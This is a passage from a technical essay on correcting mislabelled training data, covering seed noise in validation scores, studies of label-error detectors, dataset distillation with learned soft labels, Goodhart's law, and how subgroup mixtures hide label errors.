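An example that every run gets right contributes nothing to this sum, and an example that half of them get right contributes the most. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points on the 10,000 test images, close to the 0.149 that Jordan measured. With 1,000 similar images, the standard deviation would be √10 times larger, or 0.47 points. The difference between two training runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.47 = 0.67 points.

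Retraining this network without changing any labels would typically move the score up or down by several predictions, while the average fix in the example moves it by 0.04 of a prediction. A search that retrains once and keeps whatever scores higher mostly selects lucky random seeds, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data. When Jordan split the test set in half and took the best quarter of runs on one half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

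Using the same seed for both trainings probably doesn't remove the noise from a neural network's score, because a changed label alters one training step, which alters all the steps after it. Jordan repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting parameters produced as much variation as changing the seed, although the result depended on how long training lasted. Some simpler classifiers, such as a vote among nearest neighbours, have no seed noise, so a change in their score does come from the label, but most fixes still won't change the score.

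Seed noise can be much larger than in Jordan's experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and saw no improvement in accuracy. They spent several weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. With only three runs, it's hard to tell whether this is ordinary variation or an occasional failed training run, though they lean towards a failed run.

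### Testing many changes together

Averaging over several trainings reduces seed noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for how many are needed. If σ is the standard deviation between trainings and Δ is the true difference between two versions of the data, then a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 90% chance of detecting the difference when each version gets about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

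trainings. With σ = 0.47 points and fixes worth 0.004 points each, the numbers come out like this:

| Wrong labels fixed together | Gain in accuracy (points) | Trainings of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | about 290,000 |
| 10 | 0.04 | about 2,900 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 116 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 29 |
| 250 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 2 | 2 |

These training runs only show whether the score rises on these particular 1,000 examples. More runs don't reduce the sampling error of the validation set.

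In the table, doubling the number of fixes in a batch cuts the number of trainings needed to a quarter, because the signal grows while the noise stays the same.

But a batch's single score covers many changes, some of which may be wrong. In a batch of 250 changes, 200 might fix wrong labels and 50 might replace correct labels with wrong ones. If each new error lowers accuracy as much as each fix raises it, the batch raises accuracy by 0.6 points, and the search accepts it along with its 50 new errors. A batch of 250 fixes would raise accuracy by 1 point, but telling the two batches apart takes 29 trainings of each, and that still doesn't show which 50 changes were wrong. Splitting the batch to find them makes the change in accuracy smaller again.

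Li and colleagues' experiments include a real case of this. They compared their method with confident learning, which flags an example when models trained on other parts of the data give its label a low probability. In 11 noisy settings, they removed the examples that each method had flagged and retrained. Average test accuracy was 90.2% with their method and 90.3% with confident learning, too close to separate, even though about 15% of the examples that confident learning removed had correct labels, compared with 6% for their method.

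Overlapping batches need fewer trainings. One can include each proposed fix in a random half of the trainings, then compare the average score with and without it, so that every training provides evidence about all 500 fixes. If the effects simply add up, about 580,000 trainings would be enough for the whole set, whereas testing each fix separately would take that many per fix. Even after this 500-fold reduction, that is far too many trainings to be practical.

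In practice, people use some other method to find suspicious labels, change them all, and see whether the model improves.

### Suspicious labels on Google Play

The model in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* is meant to predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules. However, the labels in its dataset record only whether an app disappeared from Google Play between two observations ("removed") or not ("stable"). The "removed" label is therefore misleading for a game whose developer lost interest and withdrew it, as is the "stable" label for spam that Google hasn't caught yet.

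Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three detectors to look for wrong labels. Isolation Forest flags apps whose features are unusual among apps with the same label. Neighborhood Disagreement flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Prediction Inconsistency trains a simple linear classifier on four fifths of the data and flags apps in the remaining fifth if the classifier predicts the opposite label. The last two flagged 232,125 and 264,694 apps, but all three flagged only 7,598 apps in common.

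The study measures performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen removed app a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable app. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a model that always ranks the pair backwards gets 0.

These are the results of removing the flagged apps from the training set and retraining:

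| Apps removed | Number | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7927 | |
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | 0.7924 | −0.0003 |
| Isolation Forest | 30,430 | 0.7909 | −0.0018 |
| Neighborhood Disagreement | 162,690 | 0.7879 | −0.0048 |
| Prediction Inconsistency | 185,451 | 0.7695 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by at least one | 275,254 | 0.7709 | −0.0218 |

Flipping labels didn't help either. In a separate test with 100,000 training apps and a baseline of 0.7941, flipping the labels on which all three detectors agreed gave 0.7935. With stricter detector settings that flagged more apps, the results were 0.7942 and 0.7886.

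The smallest changes in AUC, such as 0.0003, are too small to interpret. By a standard formula, an AUC near 0.79 on 261,155 test apps has a standard error of about 0.0009. A paired comparison would be more precise, but Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests and used a single fixed seed, so we don't know how much of such a change is noise.

The large losses are more informative. Removing the apps that Prediction Inconsistency flagged lowered accuracy by 0.0232. The smaller training set can't fully explain the drop, because a similar model trained on only 50,000 apps reached 0.7938. The flagged apps must have contained useful information. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest that many were hard cases that the model needs in order to learn where the boundary lies, and that a linear detector will flag any pattern it can't represent, even when the label is correct. The test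 labels come from the same two observations and probably contain the same errors.

None of this shows whether the flagged labels were wrong, so Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model only on flagged apps. Trained on the 3,021 apps that all three detectors flagged in that part of the training data, it scored an AUC of 0.2518 on the test set, which means it had learned the relationship between features and labels backwards. They call this the strongest evidence of systematic label inconsistency, but add that it doesn't prove every flagged label wrong.

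The reversal is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks, because the way the apps were selected partly causes it. Two of the three detectors pick apps because their labels contradict what their features suggest. Suppose we took a correctly labelled list of people's heights and sexes and kept only the short men and tall women. A classifier trained on this group would learn that short people are men, and would do far worse than chance on everyone else, even though every label was correct. Isolation Forest doesn't select apps for this kind of contradiction, and a model trained on the apps it flagged scored 0.6039. We would expect this whether or not the other two detectors had found real errors.

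The study's outside checks are better evidence. They use VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and Quark Engine, which rates the risk of Android apps. An app with a misleading "removed" label should be less likely to be malware. All three detectors had flagged 0.68% of the apps labelled "removed". The share was 0.55% among those that at least one VirusTotal engine detected and Quark Engine rated as risky. When the threshold was five engines, it was 0.29%, less than half the overall share.

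This only partly supports the flags on removed apps. An app can break Google's rules without being malware, for example by spamming, so a clean scan doesn't mean its label is wrong. And 55 of the flagged apps met the strictest threshold, so their "removed" labels are probably right. The checks didn't support the flags on stable apps. Flagged apps seemed over-represented among those confirmed harmless, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for how long ago the apps had last been updated.

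### Removing half the errors without any gain

Köhler, Autenrieth and Beluch (2019), in *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels*, ran an older experiment on images whose true labels were known, unlike those on Google Play. They gave random wrong labels to 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, then tried to repair them in rounds. In each round they trained an ensemble of networks, picked the 5,000 images it was least certain about, and replaced their labels with the ensemble's own predictions from early in training, before it had memorised the errors. In another version, they gave the selected images their true labels instead.

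| Round | Wrong labels, own predictions | Accuracy | Wrong labels, true labels supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 77.5% | 20,000 | 77.3% |
| 2 | 16,803 | 77.5% | 15,284 | 79.6% |
| 3 | 13,979 | 77.5% | 10,775 | 81.2% |
| 4 | 11,804 | 77.3% | 6,797 | 82.6% |
| 5 | 10,773 | 76.7% | 3,671 | 84.7% |

The method removed almost half the wrong labels using its own predictions, but accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be seed noise. Anyone judging the correction by accuracy would have concluded that it had failed. With the true labels, accuracy rose every round and came close to the 87% the same network reaches on clean data.

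The training sets in the fifth round on the left and the third round on the right had almost the same number of wrong labels (10,773 and 10,775), but the accuracies were 76.7% and 81.2%. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a 4.5-point gap, so the difference must come from which labels were wrong and what they had been changed to.

Köhler and colleagues looked at the errors that remained. The ensemble could correct a label only if it could already classify the image, so the corrections gave the next ensemble little new information. The images that still had wrong labels were the difficult ones that mattered for improving the classifier. A second reason may be that relabelling replaced random errors with consistent ones. The original random errors partly cancelled out, like the random noise described earlier. But when the ensemble mislabels a difficult cat, it probably labels it a dog and does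 the same to similar cats, and the next ensemble can learn consistent errors like these more easily.

Even the successful version fits the estimate at the start of this section. It fixed 16,329 labels and gained 7.4 points of accuracy, an average of about 0.0005 points per label.

### Cleaning and accuracy across many datasets

In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) tested four methods of finding wrong labels in 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They added four types of synthetic label noise at rates of up to 40%, removed the examples each method flagged, and trained several kinds of classifier on the rest. The methods differed in how well they found wrong labels, but three of the four, including SimiFeat, the best detector, didn't lead to significantly better classifiers than no cleaning. The fourth, confident learning, led to worse ones.

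Goswami and colleagues report results for 16 datasets. With uniform noise, SimiFeat raised the F1 score on ten of them, lowered it on five and left one unchanged, and the average change was roughly zero. They conclude that deep learning models are fairly robust to label noise, and that one should measure error detection separately from the final classifier's performance.

That conclusion seems right, but cleaning could still help in some cases despite the lack of a significant difference. The figures average over noise rates from 2% to 40%, and cleaning can do little for accuracy when only 2% of the labels are wrong. Goswami and colleagues also deliberately limited how much they tuned the methods, which may explain why confident learning did badly here but matched the best method in Li and colleagues' experiments.

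Li and colleagues found their larger gains in networks that were trained well past the point of best test accuracy and had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Removing wrong labels helps such networks a lot, but it helps less when training stops earlier.

Other recent tests also find improvements when there is a lot of noise. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that its method raised accuracy on a set of news articles from 71.2% to 75.5%. Nguyen and colleagues tested Canola in 18 settings. It reduced the label error rate in all of them and raised F1 in 14. What is striking is how much the gain varies for a similar reduction in errors:

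| Data and source of labels | Error rate before → after | F1 before → after | F1 gained per point of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, labels spread from similar images | 14.6% → 10.6% | 81.1 → 88.6 | 1.9 |
| Aerial images, labels from a language model | 35.9% → 21.2% | 62.5 → 77.2 | 1.0 |
| News articles, labels spread from similar articles | 16.0% → 10.7% | 87.2 → 87.4 | 0.04 |
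| Organ scans, labels spread from similar scans | 27.6% → 21.5% | 80.4 → 75.1 | −0.9 |

Fixing a given number of wrong labels does not improve a classifier's performance by a fixed amount, so the improvement in labels can't be used to calculate the improvement in performance, or the reverse.

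## Can wrong labels score as well as right ones?

More validation examples and more training runs make a score more precise, but they don't guarantee that the true labels score highest. Very different label vectors can produce the same classifier, and a wrong label vector can produce a better classifier than the true one.

### Eight animals on a line

The simplest case uses a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. The classifier has no seed noise, and we can trace the effect of every label by hand.

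Suppose the training set has eight animals, A to H, weighing 1 kg, 2 kg and so on up to 8 kg. A to D are cats and E to H are dogs. The classifier gives each new animal the label of the training animal closest to it in weight. The validation set has two cats, of 1.9 and 4.1 kg, and two dogs, of 5.2 and 7.1 kg. Their nearest neighbours in the training set are B, D, E and G, so the labels of A, C, F and H affect no validation prediction. All 2⁴ = 16 ways to label those four animals get the same score. If B, D, E and G have correct labels, that score is 100%, even when the other four labels are all wrong.

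If u training examples are not the nearest neighbour of any validation example and there are K classes, then K^u label vectors get the same validation score. Each validation example has only one nearest neighbour, so a validation set of m examples can test at most m training labels. With this classifier, the Roman numeral competition's 813 validation images would have left at least 1,254 of the 2,067 training labels untested. Even with only two possible labels per image, those labels could be filled in about 10^377 ways without changing the score.

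A wrong label can also score higher than the true one. If the validation set also included two small dogs, weighing 4.3 and 4.4 kg, both would be nearest to D, which is a cat. With all eight training labels correct, the classifier would get four of the six validation animals right. With D relabeled as a dog, it would get the 4.1 kg cat wrong but both small dogs right, for a total of five.

A larger validation set would reverse this result if the two small dogs were a fluke. But if dogs really are more common than cats between 3.5 and 4.5 kg, a larger set would only confirm it. The classifier copies D's label to every animal in that range, so the label with the best score is the most common class there. Write $V_i$ for the validation examples whose nearest neighbour is training example i. The label that maximises validation accuracy is

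$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{j \in V_i} \mathbb{1}[\,u_j = c\,]$$

where $u_j$ is the trusted label of validation example j. The true class of example i doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. If $V_i$ is empty, every label is equally good.

### Correct but unusual labels

Wrong labels can also raise accuracy when examples look the same but belong to different classes. Imagine 100 X-rays that no classifier can tell apart. Biopsies show that 70 of the patients are healthy and 30 have a disease, and all the labels are correct. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier in effect copies a random label from this group to each new patient of the same kind, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If someone wrongly changes the 30 "diseased" labels to "healthy", the error rate falls to 30%, and accuracy rises by 12 percentage points.

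In *Achieving the time of 1-NN, but the accuracy of k-NN*, Xue and Kpotufe (2017) deliberately replace training labels with the majority label among the k nearest neighbours, then run a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on a sample of the relabelled examples. With the original labels, this kind of classifier stops improving early as the dataset grows. With the new labels, it can approach the best possible accuracy about as quickly as a full vote among k neighbours, while looking up only one neighbour per prediction. Some of the new labels are false, but that doesn't matter for the paper's purpose, which is fast and accurate prediction.

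The gain from relabelling depends on the classifier. One that takes a vote among many neighbours would already predict "healthy" for nearly all of these patients, so relabelling would add little. What the label is meant to record also matters. If there were no biopsies and the labels were radiologists' opinions, the most common opinion might well be the best label available.

### Teaching Japanese characters with English letters

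The most striking evidence comes from research that tried to learn useful labels, whether or not they were true. It grew out of dataset distillation, which began in 2018 as a way to compress a large training set into a few artificial images. In *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019) replaced hard labels, which name a single class, with soft labels that were learned along with the images. They used five artificial images to train a network that recognised the ten handwritten digits with almost 92% accuracy.

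Five examples can teach ten classes because each soft label carries information about several classes. Suppose one training point is labeled 60% red and 40% green, and another 60% blue and 40% green. A classifier that averages the two labels halfway between the points gets 30% red, 30% blue and 40% green, so it predicts green, although neither point is mainly green.

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2020), in *Flexible Dataset Distillation*, then kept the images fixed and learned only the labels. They took a small random set of real images, which they called base examples, and a large target dataset with correct labels. The images could even come from a different dataset than the target. The method works like this:

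1. Give every base example the same soft label, with equal probability for each target class.
2. Train a network for one step on some base examples with their current labels.
3. Measure its loss on real examples from the target dataset, and adjust the soft labels in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Repeat. Whenever accuracy on the target stops improving, restart the network from new random parameters, so that the labels don't come to depend on one particular network.
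5. At intervals, train a new network from scratch on the base examples and score it on validation examples from the target dataset. Keep the labels with the best score.

The last step is the retrain-and-score loop, and the third step resembles meta label correction. In both, a target example most affects a base example's label when the two images are similar and the current prediction for the target example is badly wrong. For example, the Japanese character "Ya" has no English counterpart, but the network can learn it from English X's and R's, which look a bit like it, if their labels are partly "Ya".

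These are the test accuracies of networks trained from scratch on the base examples. Guessing would get 10% in every row.

| Training images | Labels | Task | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | True | CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Learned | CIFAR-10 | 25.7% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Photographs of birds | Learned | CIFAR-10 | 26.9% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
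| English letters | Learned | Ten Japanese characters | 31.9% | 51.9% | 59.8% |

A second version of the method reached 63.8% on the Japanese characters with 500 letters. None of these networks was trained on Japanese characters. A network trained on the letters with their ordinary labels did no better than chance on the Japanese task.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is even more relevant to label correction. With the same 100 photographs, the learned labels scored more than 12 points higher than the true ones. A network trained on 100 photographs of birds with learned labels also learned more about frogs, ships and aeroplanes than one trained on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with true labels.

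Retraining with a different network wouldn't necessarily expose such labels. Bohdal and colleagues learned labels for 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with one type of network, then used them to train two other types. Those networks reached 32.7% and 31.0% accuracy with the learned labels, compared with 21.6% and 23.4% with the true ones.

The learned labels gave the new network information from the target dataset, which had about 50,000 labelled examples in most of the experiments. Around 5,000 target examples were enough for similar results, but that is still far more than the number of base examples. Someone correcting labels usually has many training examples and a small validation set, so there is less information to pass on. The experiments show that false labels can score better than true ones, but not how often an ordinary search would find such labels.

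### What later work found in soft labels

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, found that soft labels explained most of the success of the leading dataset distillation methods. They took random real photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and gave them soft labels, which were the predictions of an already trained "expert" network. A new network trained on ten of these photographs per class reached 23.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% with ordinary labels. This was about as accurate as a network trained on carefully optimised artificial images.

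The most useful expert was often a bad classifier. On a smaller collection with 200 classes and one photograph per class, the best labels came from an expert that had stopped training after 11 passes through the data. Its top guess for one photograph of a German Shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%. When Qin and colleagues optimised the labels directly without any expert, the results most resembled the labels of an expert stopped after about 13 passes. Networks trained on these optimised labels reached 13.5% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for networks trained on the true labels.

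They also removed every photograph of a class, but kept the probabilities that the soft labels of other photographs gave to that class. The new network could still recognise the class, with only a small loss of accuracy. When they instead kept the one photograph of the class but deleted the class from the soft labels of all other photographs, accuracy on that class fell to zero.

Soft labels probably work partly because they truthfully describe what an image resembles. A German Shepherd does look more like a bison than like a teapot. But Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, show that this can't be the full explanation. They trained a network to memorise random points with random labels from three classes, so the labels described nothing about the points. A second network then learned from the first one's soft labels for 60% of the points. It classified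 about half of the remaining points correctly, while a network trained on the hard labels got about 30%, no better than chance. In some larger experiments of this kind, the second network got all the remaining points right. The soft labels contained information about how the first network computes its answers, including answers for points that the second network had never seen.

In an even more extreme case, the training targets don't refer to the classes at all. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network learns only to copy these extra outputs, on images of random noise, and afterwards recognises digits far better than chance. This works because both networks start from the same parameters, a condition few label searches would meet. Learning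 the digits changes the layers that all the outputs share, and copying the extra outputs pushes the second network's shared layers in a similar direction.

By 2025, researchers in dataset distillation had begun to distrust accuracy as a measure of data quality. *DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that training on images of random noise gives accuracy well above chance when the images have soft labels from a trained network. It proposes measuring how much better a dataset does than random images under the same training procedure, and how close it comes to the full dataset when both have hard labels.

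### Goodhart's law

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

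*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this result. Three of them (regressional, extremal and causal) apply to label correction. The fourth, in which another person games the measure, matters less here.

Regressional failure comes from chance. If a score is the true quality plus noise, then picking the highest score also picks favourable noise. Suppose that the true accuracies of the candidate label vectors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the noise has one of 0.47, the seed noise estimated earlier for 1,000 validation images. If both are normally distributed, the expected true lead of a candidate is

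$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.47^2} \approx 15\%$$

of its measured lead. The winner is still better than average, just by much less than it seems, although repeated scoring on one validation set makes the exaggeration worse.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. When Köhler and colleagues supplied true labels for thousands of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose in every round. This is evidence that higher accuracy means truer labels only for datasets with ordinary errors and ordinary corrections. A strong enough search can reach labels nothing like the ones in those datasets, such as those Bohdal and colleagues learned.

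El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Depending on the distribution of these gaps, optimizing the measure further can stop helping the goal or start to harm it. Nobody seems to have measured this distribution for label vectors, so we can't use the theorem to predict which will happen in a particular label search.

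In causal failure, an action raises the measure without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of choosing answers by length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but choosing answers for their length doesn't make them more informative. Similarly, true labels usually produce a good classifier, which gets a high score, but a search that changes labels to raise the score can produce a good classifier without finding the true labels. Relabelling the 30 diseased patients did this by making the classifier's predictions more consistent.

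These mechanisms often occur together, and label distillation is an example of both extremal and causal failure. But of the three, a test set can expose only chance, because a classifier that scored best in validation by luck does worse on new data. The networks trained on learned labels did perform better, and all their accuracies in the table were measured on test images.

### Can restrictions rule out the false solutions?

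A defender of the method could reply that nobody correcting a dataset would accept English letters labelled as Japanese characters. A realistic search would use hard labels, change only a few of them, and assume something about how the errors arose. Each of these restrictions removes many false solutions.

Hard labels assume that every example belongs to exactly one class. They leave much less room for hidden information. In an experiment on arithmetic, Behrens and Zdeborová made the soft labels sharper until they were nearly hard, and the second network's performance no longer depended on what the first had learned. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, found that hard labels also make accuracy depend much more on the images. They compared several ways of choosing 100 ImageNet photographs per class:

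| Photographs chosen | Hard labels | Many soft labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest to classify | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Random | 40.9% | 62.9% |
| Best level of difficulty | 47.2% | 63.3% |

With hard labels, accuracy is a much better guide to which photographs are useful for training. It still isn't a guide to which labels are true, and the eight animals had hard labels from the start. Many hard labels together can also have almost the same effect as soft ones. If 30 of 100 nearly identical images have the label "Ya" and the other 70 have the label "X", a network learns almost the same thing as it would from 100 soft labels of 30% "Ya" and 70% "X".

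Limiting the number of changes assumes that most of the original labels are right. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of label changes after which the retrained model classifies every trusted example correctly and agrees with the new training labels. To make this problem solvable, they allow soft labels during the search, penalise any probability taken away from an original label, and use models whose training has a single best solution.

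The method can find systematic errors as well as isolated ones. In an invented example, a ministry should hire graduates based only on their education, but its past decisions discriminate against some well-educated applicants because of their ancestry. With only two trusted examples, too few to train a fair classifier, the method flags many of the biased labels.

The smallest change still isn't always the true one. Suppose A and B in the first example both have the wrong label "dog". Relabelling B alone gives a perfect score on the four original validation animals, so correcting A as well couldn't raise it. With the two small dogs added, a single change that gives D a wrong label raises the score. Limiting the number of changes can also leave too many candidates to check individually. With 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, allowing at most 100 changes reduces the number of label vectors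 from about 10^301 to about 10^140. Zhang, Zhu and Wright treat the flagged labels as possible errors for an expert to check, which seems right.

A noise model assumes a particular pattern of errors, such as every label having the same chance of being wrong. This allows us to estimate the probability that a given label is wrong. Suppose that 20% of cat and dog labels are flipped at random, and a photograph with the label "cat" has features that belong to a dog 95% of the time. The probability that the label is wrong is

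$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 83\%$$

Relabelling 100 such photographs would fix about 83 errors and create about 17. That would leave fewer errors overall, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

A noise model is more helpful for training a good classifier. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) prove in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* that if random noise affects all classes equally, a vote among nearest neighbours approaches the best possible accuracy at the same rate as with clean labels. If some classes have more noise than others, the vote still gets most examples right but fails on a few. For example, if 55% of the animals in some region are dogs, 30% of dogs are labelled "cat" and all cats are labelled correctly, only 38.5% of the labels there are "dog", so the vote wrongly picks "cat". These guarantees don't hold when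 errors depend on the features in an unknown way.

Under stronger assumptions, it is possible to identify every wrong label. Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2020), in *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*, consider labels that are numbers, such as film ratings, and assume that

$$y_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + \gamma_i + \epsilon_i$$

where β describes the true relationship between features and labels, $\epsilon_i$ is ordinary noise, and $\gamma_i$ is zero unless label i is wrong. They fit β and all the $\gamma_i$ together, using the suspect data and a set of trusted examples, with a penalty on the total size of the $\gamma_i$ so that most of them come out as exactly zero. The labels with a nonzero $\gamma_i$ are the ones the method flags.

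They prove that, with the right penalty, this finds all the wrong labels and no others if three conditions hold. The data must allow only one best solution. The examples with wrong labels must not have too much influence relative to the correct and trusted ones. And every error must be large enough to stand out from ordinary noise, which becomes harder as the dataset grows. With 1,000 labels, ordinary noise alone can reach nearly four standard deviations, so smaller errors are easy to miss. If only the first two conditions hold, a large enough penalty still ensures that every flagged label is wrong, but some wrong labels may not be flagged.

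Trusted examples make these conditions easier to meet, but only if they are informative about the wrong labels. In one case that Zhang, Zhu and Loh analyse, the only trusted examples that help are those that share feature directions with the wrong labels, much as a validation animal tests only the label of its nearest neighbour. The conditions also depend on which labels are wrong, so one can't check them in advance on real data. This method also uses information that validation accuracy leaves out, because it compares each training label directly with the fitted model's prediction.

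## Why do mixed datasets hide wrong labels?

Validation accuracy is an average over all validation examples, so it can rise while the labels in one part of the dataset get worse. This happens most easily when the dataset is a mixture, such as chest X-rays of adults and infants from several hospitals.

### Three ways to be mixed

Researchers call such data "heterogeneous", a word that covers three different situations.

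Subgroups may need different training examples. An infant's heart normally takes up a larger share of the chest than an adult's, so a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts learns little about infants from X-rays of adults. Even if every label is correct, the classifier may do badly on infants because the training data contain too few of their X-rays.

Label errors may also cluster in one subgroup. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show infants, the rest show adults, and someone used to reading adult X-rays labels all 10,000. This person mislabels 98 of the adult X-rays and 80 of the infant ones, mostly by calling normal hearts enlarged. The label error rate is 1% for adults and 40% for infants, but only 1.8% overall, so the dataset looks clean. As *GFLC* (2025) notes, forcing a classifier to give groups similar results without allowing for their different error rates can make it both less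 accurate and less fair.

Errors can cluster in one class even if every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose 22 of every 100 bird photographs show waterbirds, 78 show landbirds, and 30% of the labels in each class are switched to the other. About 15 waterbirds are still labeled "waterbird", but so are about 23 landbirds, so 60% of the "waterbird" labels are wrong, compared with 11% of the "landbird" labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports the same 60% for a real collection of bird photographs with 30% noise.

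Finally, sources may follow different labelling conventions. One hospital may call a heart enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest, and another only if an ultrasound scan confirms it. Each label is correct by its own hospital's rule, but the validation labels may follow only one rule. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the labels are outlines drawn on images and those for one subgroup are systematically off. Standard methods for noisy labels didn't close the gap in performance between subgroups. Another method gave the network each image's subgroup as an input, then had it produce outlines in the style of the cleaner subgroup. This reduced the gap from 21.0% to 8.9%.

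*CAVA* (2026) includes an extreme case of mismatched conventions. Its training labels name a class that the image does *not* belong to, such as "not a cat", so a label is wrong if the image does show a cat. One comparison method, which computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier using 2,000 validation images, treats "not a cat" as "cat", so the wrong labels appear correct. Its AUC was between 0.000 and 0.005 in all eight tests because it ranked the wrong labels as the most valuable data.

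Any of the three situations can lead to low accuracy on infants, but each has a different remedy. The dataset may need more X-rays of infants, corrected labels, or a single rule for what counts as enlarged, and we can't determine which from validation accuracy.

### A small subgroup in a large average

If a subgroup makes up a share s of the validation set, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = s\,\Delta_{\text{sub}} + (1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

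Suppose 2% of a validation set of 1,000 X-rays, or 20 X-rays, are of infants. Someone corrects the infants' labels, and accuracy on infants rises from 60% to 80%. That is only four more correct predictions, so overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, which is less than the seed noise of 0.47 points estimated earlier for 1,000 images.

Now suppose that someone relabels the infants by the adult rule instead. This adds wrong labels and lowers accuracy on infants by 10 points. But it also makes the training data more consistent, and accuracy on everyone else rises by 0.5 points. The overall change is

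$$0.02 \times (-10) + 0.98 \times 0.5 = +0.29$$

points, so the search keeps the new errors. It would keep them even if infants lost 24 points, because the loss only outweighs the gain above 24.5.

Reporting accuracy on infants separately would reveal a large drop, but 20 X-rays are too few to measure a small one. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 400 infants, and finding that many by random sampling would take a validation set of 20,000 X-rays. Collecting X-rays of infants on purpose would be much cheaper.

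### What the validation set covers

Whether the search keeps a change depends on how many infants happen to be in the validation set. These are the results for the same relabelling by the adult rule:

| Infants in the validation set | Change in validation accuracy (points) | Search keeps the change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.50 | Yes |
| 2% | +0.29 | Yes |
| 5% | −0.03 | No |
| 10% | −0.55 | No |

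If infants are 2% of the validation set but 10% of the patients at the hospital that uses the classifier, the search keeps a change that makes the classifier less accurate at that hospital.

If the validation set contains no infants, the infants' training labels affect validation accuracy only by changing the model's predictions for adults. Choosing labels by validation accuracy then favors whichever infant labels most improve the predictions for adults, whether or not those labels are correct.

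Gradient methods have the same problem, because they give low weights to training examples that resemble nothing in the validation set. If the validation set has no similar infants, a correctly labelled infant gets a low weight, just as a mislabelled one would.

Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022) used this to design a validation set in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*. Their method picks validation examples from training data whose labels are probably correct, aiming for a set that is balanced between classes, has clean labels and resembles as much of the training data as possible. They tested it on versions of CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise, in which the largest class had up to 200 times as many images as the smallest. One version of the method chose the validation examples that gave the training data the highest total weight. Another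 also made sure each training example had a close match in the validation set.

| Largest class compared with smallest | Test accuracy, highest total weight | Test accuracy, a match for each example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 68.8% | 89.0% |
| 50 times | 37.6% | 79.1% |
| 200 times | 23.4% | 65.9% |

Hoang and colleagues explain that without the second requirement, most of the chosen examples can come from the same region of the data. But coverage may not explain the whole difference, because both versions chose from noisy data and the first version may have picked more wrong labels. In another comparison, choosing the examples the classifier was most confident about worked worse than choosing at random, perhaps because confident examples are mostly easy, typical ones.

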